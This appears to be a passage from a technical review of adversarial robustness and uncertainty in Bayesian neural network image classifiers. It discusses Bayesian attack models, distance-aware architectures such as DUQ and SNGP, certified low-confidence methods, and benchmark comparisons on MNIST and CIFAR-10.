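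If an adversarially trained BNN resists attacks, its robustness may come from the training rather than from being Bayesian, so a fair test has to compare it with a non-Bayesian network trained on equally strong attacks.

### Making the attacker part of the model

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, try to keep the probabilities consistent. They treat the attacker as a random process that turns a clean image $x$ into an altered one $x'$, with a distribution that may depend on the weights. The probability of a label is then an average over possible attacks:

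$$p(y \mid x, w) = \int p(y \mid x', w)\,p(x' \mid x, w)\,dx'$$

These probabilities add up to 1, so Bayes' rule gives a proper posterior. This requires an attack that does not depend on the true label, so an attack such as PGD, which normally raises the loss for the true label, would have to use the model's own prediction instead. Arce and colleagues also prove that an earlier method, Bayesian Adversarial Learning, uses conditional distributions that cannot all come from one joint distribution, so it has no valid posterior to sample from.

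The integral makes training difficult, so the method replaces the logarithm of the average with the average of the logarithms, which gives a lower bound that is easier to maximise. The training objective is the usual variational one, evaluated on randomly attacked images. This is close to what a practitioner would do without the framework.

A second version of the defence does not change training and instead tries to undo the attack when the model is used. It weights each training image by how likely the attacker would have been to turn it into the observed image, then takes the weighted average of the model's predictions for the training images. If the attack is Gaussian noise, this is a soft version of the nearest-neighbour rule. The weights always add up to 1, so an image far from all the data still gets the label of the nearest training image. The defence therefore does not give the "don't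 know" answer that Gal and Smith require for garbage inputs.

Arce and colleagues tested variational BNNs on MNIST with perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 2. The next table shows accuracy, and the average negative log-likelihood under PGD (lower is better).

| Defence | Clean | PGD | PGD+ | Negative log-likelihood, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 53% | 16.3 |
| Adversarial training, one-step attacks | 87% | 14% | 60% | 14.9 |
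| One-step attacks with added noise | 96% | 67% | 84% | 3.6 |
| Mixture of several attacks | 97% | 70% | 87% | 2.9 |
| Attacks from a trained network | 96% | 60% | 83% | 4.6 |
| Undoing the attack, fixed posterior | 87% | 77% | 85% | 10.7 |
| Undoing the attack, updated posterior | 89% | 81% | 84% | 4.1 |

Training on a mixture of attacks raised accuracy under PGD from 6% to 70% without lowering clean accuracy. But the adversarial training in the comparison used only one-step attacks, and training on those often leaves a network vulnerable to attacks with many steps. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary network on many-step PGD and kept about 89% accuracy on MNIST at the usual limit of 0.3 per pixel. Pau de Jorge and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding noise to one-step training also helps ordinary networks. The increase from 14% to 67% may therefore come more from the noise than from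 the Bayesian treatment.

The PGD+ column does not show whether the defences prevent confident errors. Unlike Feng and colleagues, Arce and colleagues used the second half of the attack to *raise* the entropy of digits, so that a filter would reject them. This pulls predictions back towards equal probabilities and sometimes restores the right label, which would explain why even the undefended BNN kept 53%.

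They also mixed digits with clothing images, attacked the images to make the digits look uncertain and the clothing look certain, and rejected the more uncertain half. The BNNs trained on a mixture of attacks, or on attacks from a trained network, had the highest accuracy on the remaining images at every attack size. This is better evidence that training can protect a network's uncertainty estimates as well as its labels.

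### Building in distance from the data

Researchers have also tried to enforce Gal and Smith's second condition, uncertainty away from the data, through the architecture. Gal and Smith developed one such method, DUQ, with Joost van Amersfoort and Yee Whye Teh in 2020. DUQ is a network with one centre per class in its feature space, and its score for a class is an RBF function of the distance from the input's features to that centre. If all the scores are low, its prediction is uncertain. DUQ has only one set of weights, so its uncertainty does not depend on disagreement between networks.

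A distance in feature space is useful only if the features preserve differences between images. DUQ encourages this with a penalty on the gradient. SNGP, which Jeremiah Liu and colleagues also published in 2020, limits the size of the weights in a residual network and puts an approximate GP with an RBF kernel on top. Each block of a residual network adds a correction to its input. If the correction has a Lipschitz constant of $\alpha < 1$, then after $K$ blocks

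$$(1-\alpha)^K\,\|x-x'\| \le \|h(x)-h(x')\| \le (1+\alpha)^K\,\|x-x'\|$$

where $h(x)$ is the vector of features. The lower limit keeps different images apart, and the upper limit keeps small changes small.

Both limits are loose for a deep network. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, distances can shrink by a factor of about 1,000 or grow by a factor of 58. The change of 0.21 that fools an ordinary CIFAR-10 network could then move the features by up to 12, perhaps into the middle of another class. These are worst cases, but attackers search for them, so distance awareness can help with unfamiliar images and still fail against adversarial ones.

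### Certified low confidence

Alexander Meinke and Matthias Hein proved a guarantee for inputs far from the data in 2020. Their method fits one simple density to the training images and another, broader one to everything else. Let $r(x)$ be the ratio of the first to the second, weighted by how common each kind of input is. With two classes, the prediction is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x)\,p_{\text{net}}(y \mid x) + \tfrac12}{r(x) + 1}$$

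Even if the network assigns probability 1 to a class, the model's confidence is at most 0.9 when $r = 4$, 0.75 when $r = 1$ and 0.55 when $r = 0.1$. Both densities are mixtures of Gaussian-like bumps, so one can bound $r$ over a ball of inputs and certify that the model is not confident anywhere in it.

This provably satisfies Gal and Smith's second condition for any network, without Bayesian inference. It offers little protection near natural images, because a small change to the image barely changes $r$, so the network's confident errors remain.

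Julian Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein extended the idea later that year to attackers who start from an unfamiliar image and try to make the network confident about it. They used interval arithmetic to bound the network's confidence over a box around each such image, and trained the network to keep that bound low. Such a certificate can rule out attacks like Feng and colleagues', which altered clothing images to make digit classifiers confident about them. The certificates cover only boxes around images that someone has checked, and the method does not certify the labels of altered natural images.

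### The yardstick from ordinary networks

In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained a large network that reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard series of four attacks, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. A Bayesian defence that always names a class has to beat that figure, not the near-zero accuracy of an undefended network.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that accuracy at this limit will plateau near 90%. They estimate that people would do about as well, because some altered images no longer show their original class, so perfect accuracy is not a sensible target.

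Ranking models at a single perturbation size can also be misleading. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured how the accuracy of 30 robust models falls as the allowed perturbation grows. Under the ℓ2 norm, choosing a different size moved 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models by at least five places in the ranking. Most results for BNNs cover only one or two sizes, and few include the share of confident errors. For a model that may answer "don't know", a curve of confident errors and coverage at each size would be more informative, plotted with the same curve for an adversarially trained network that rejects its least confident predictions.
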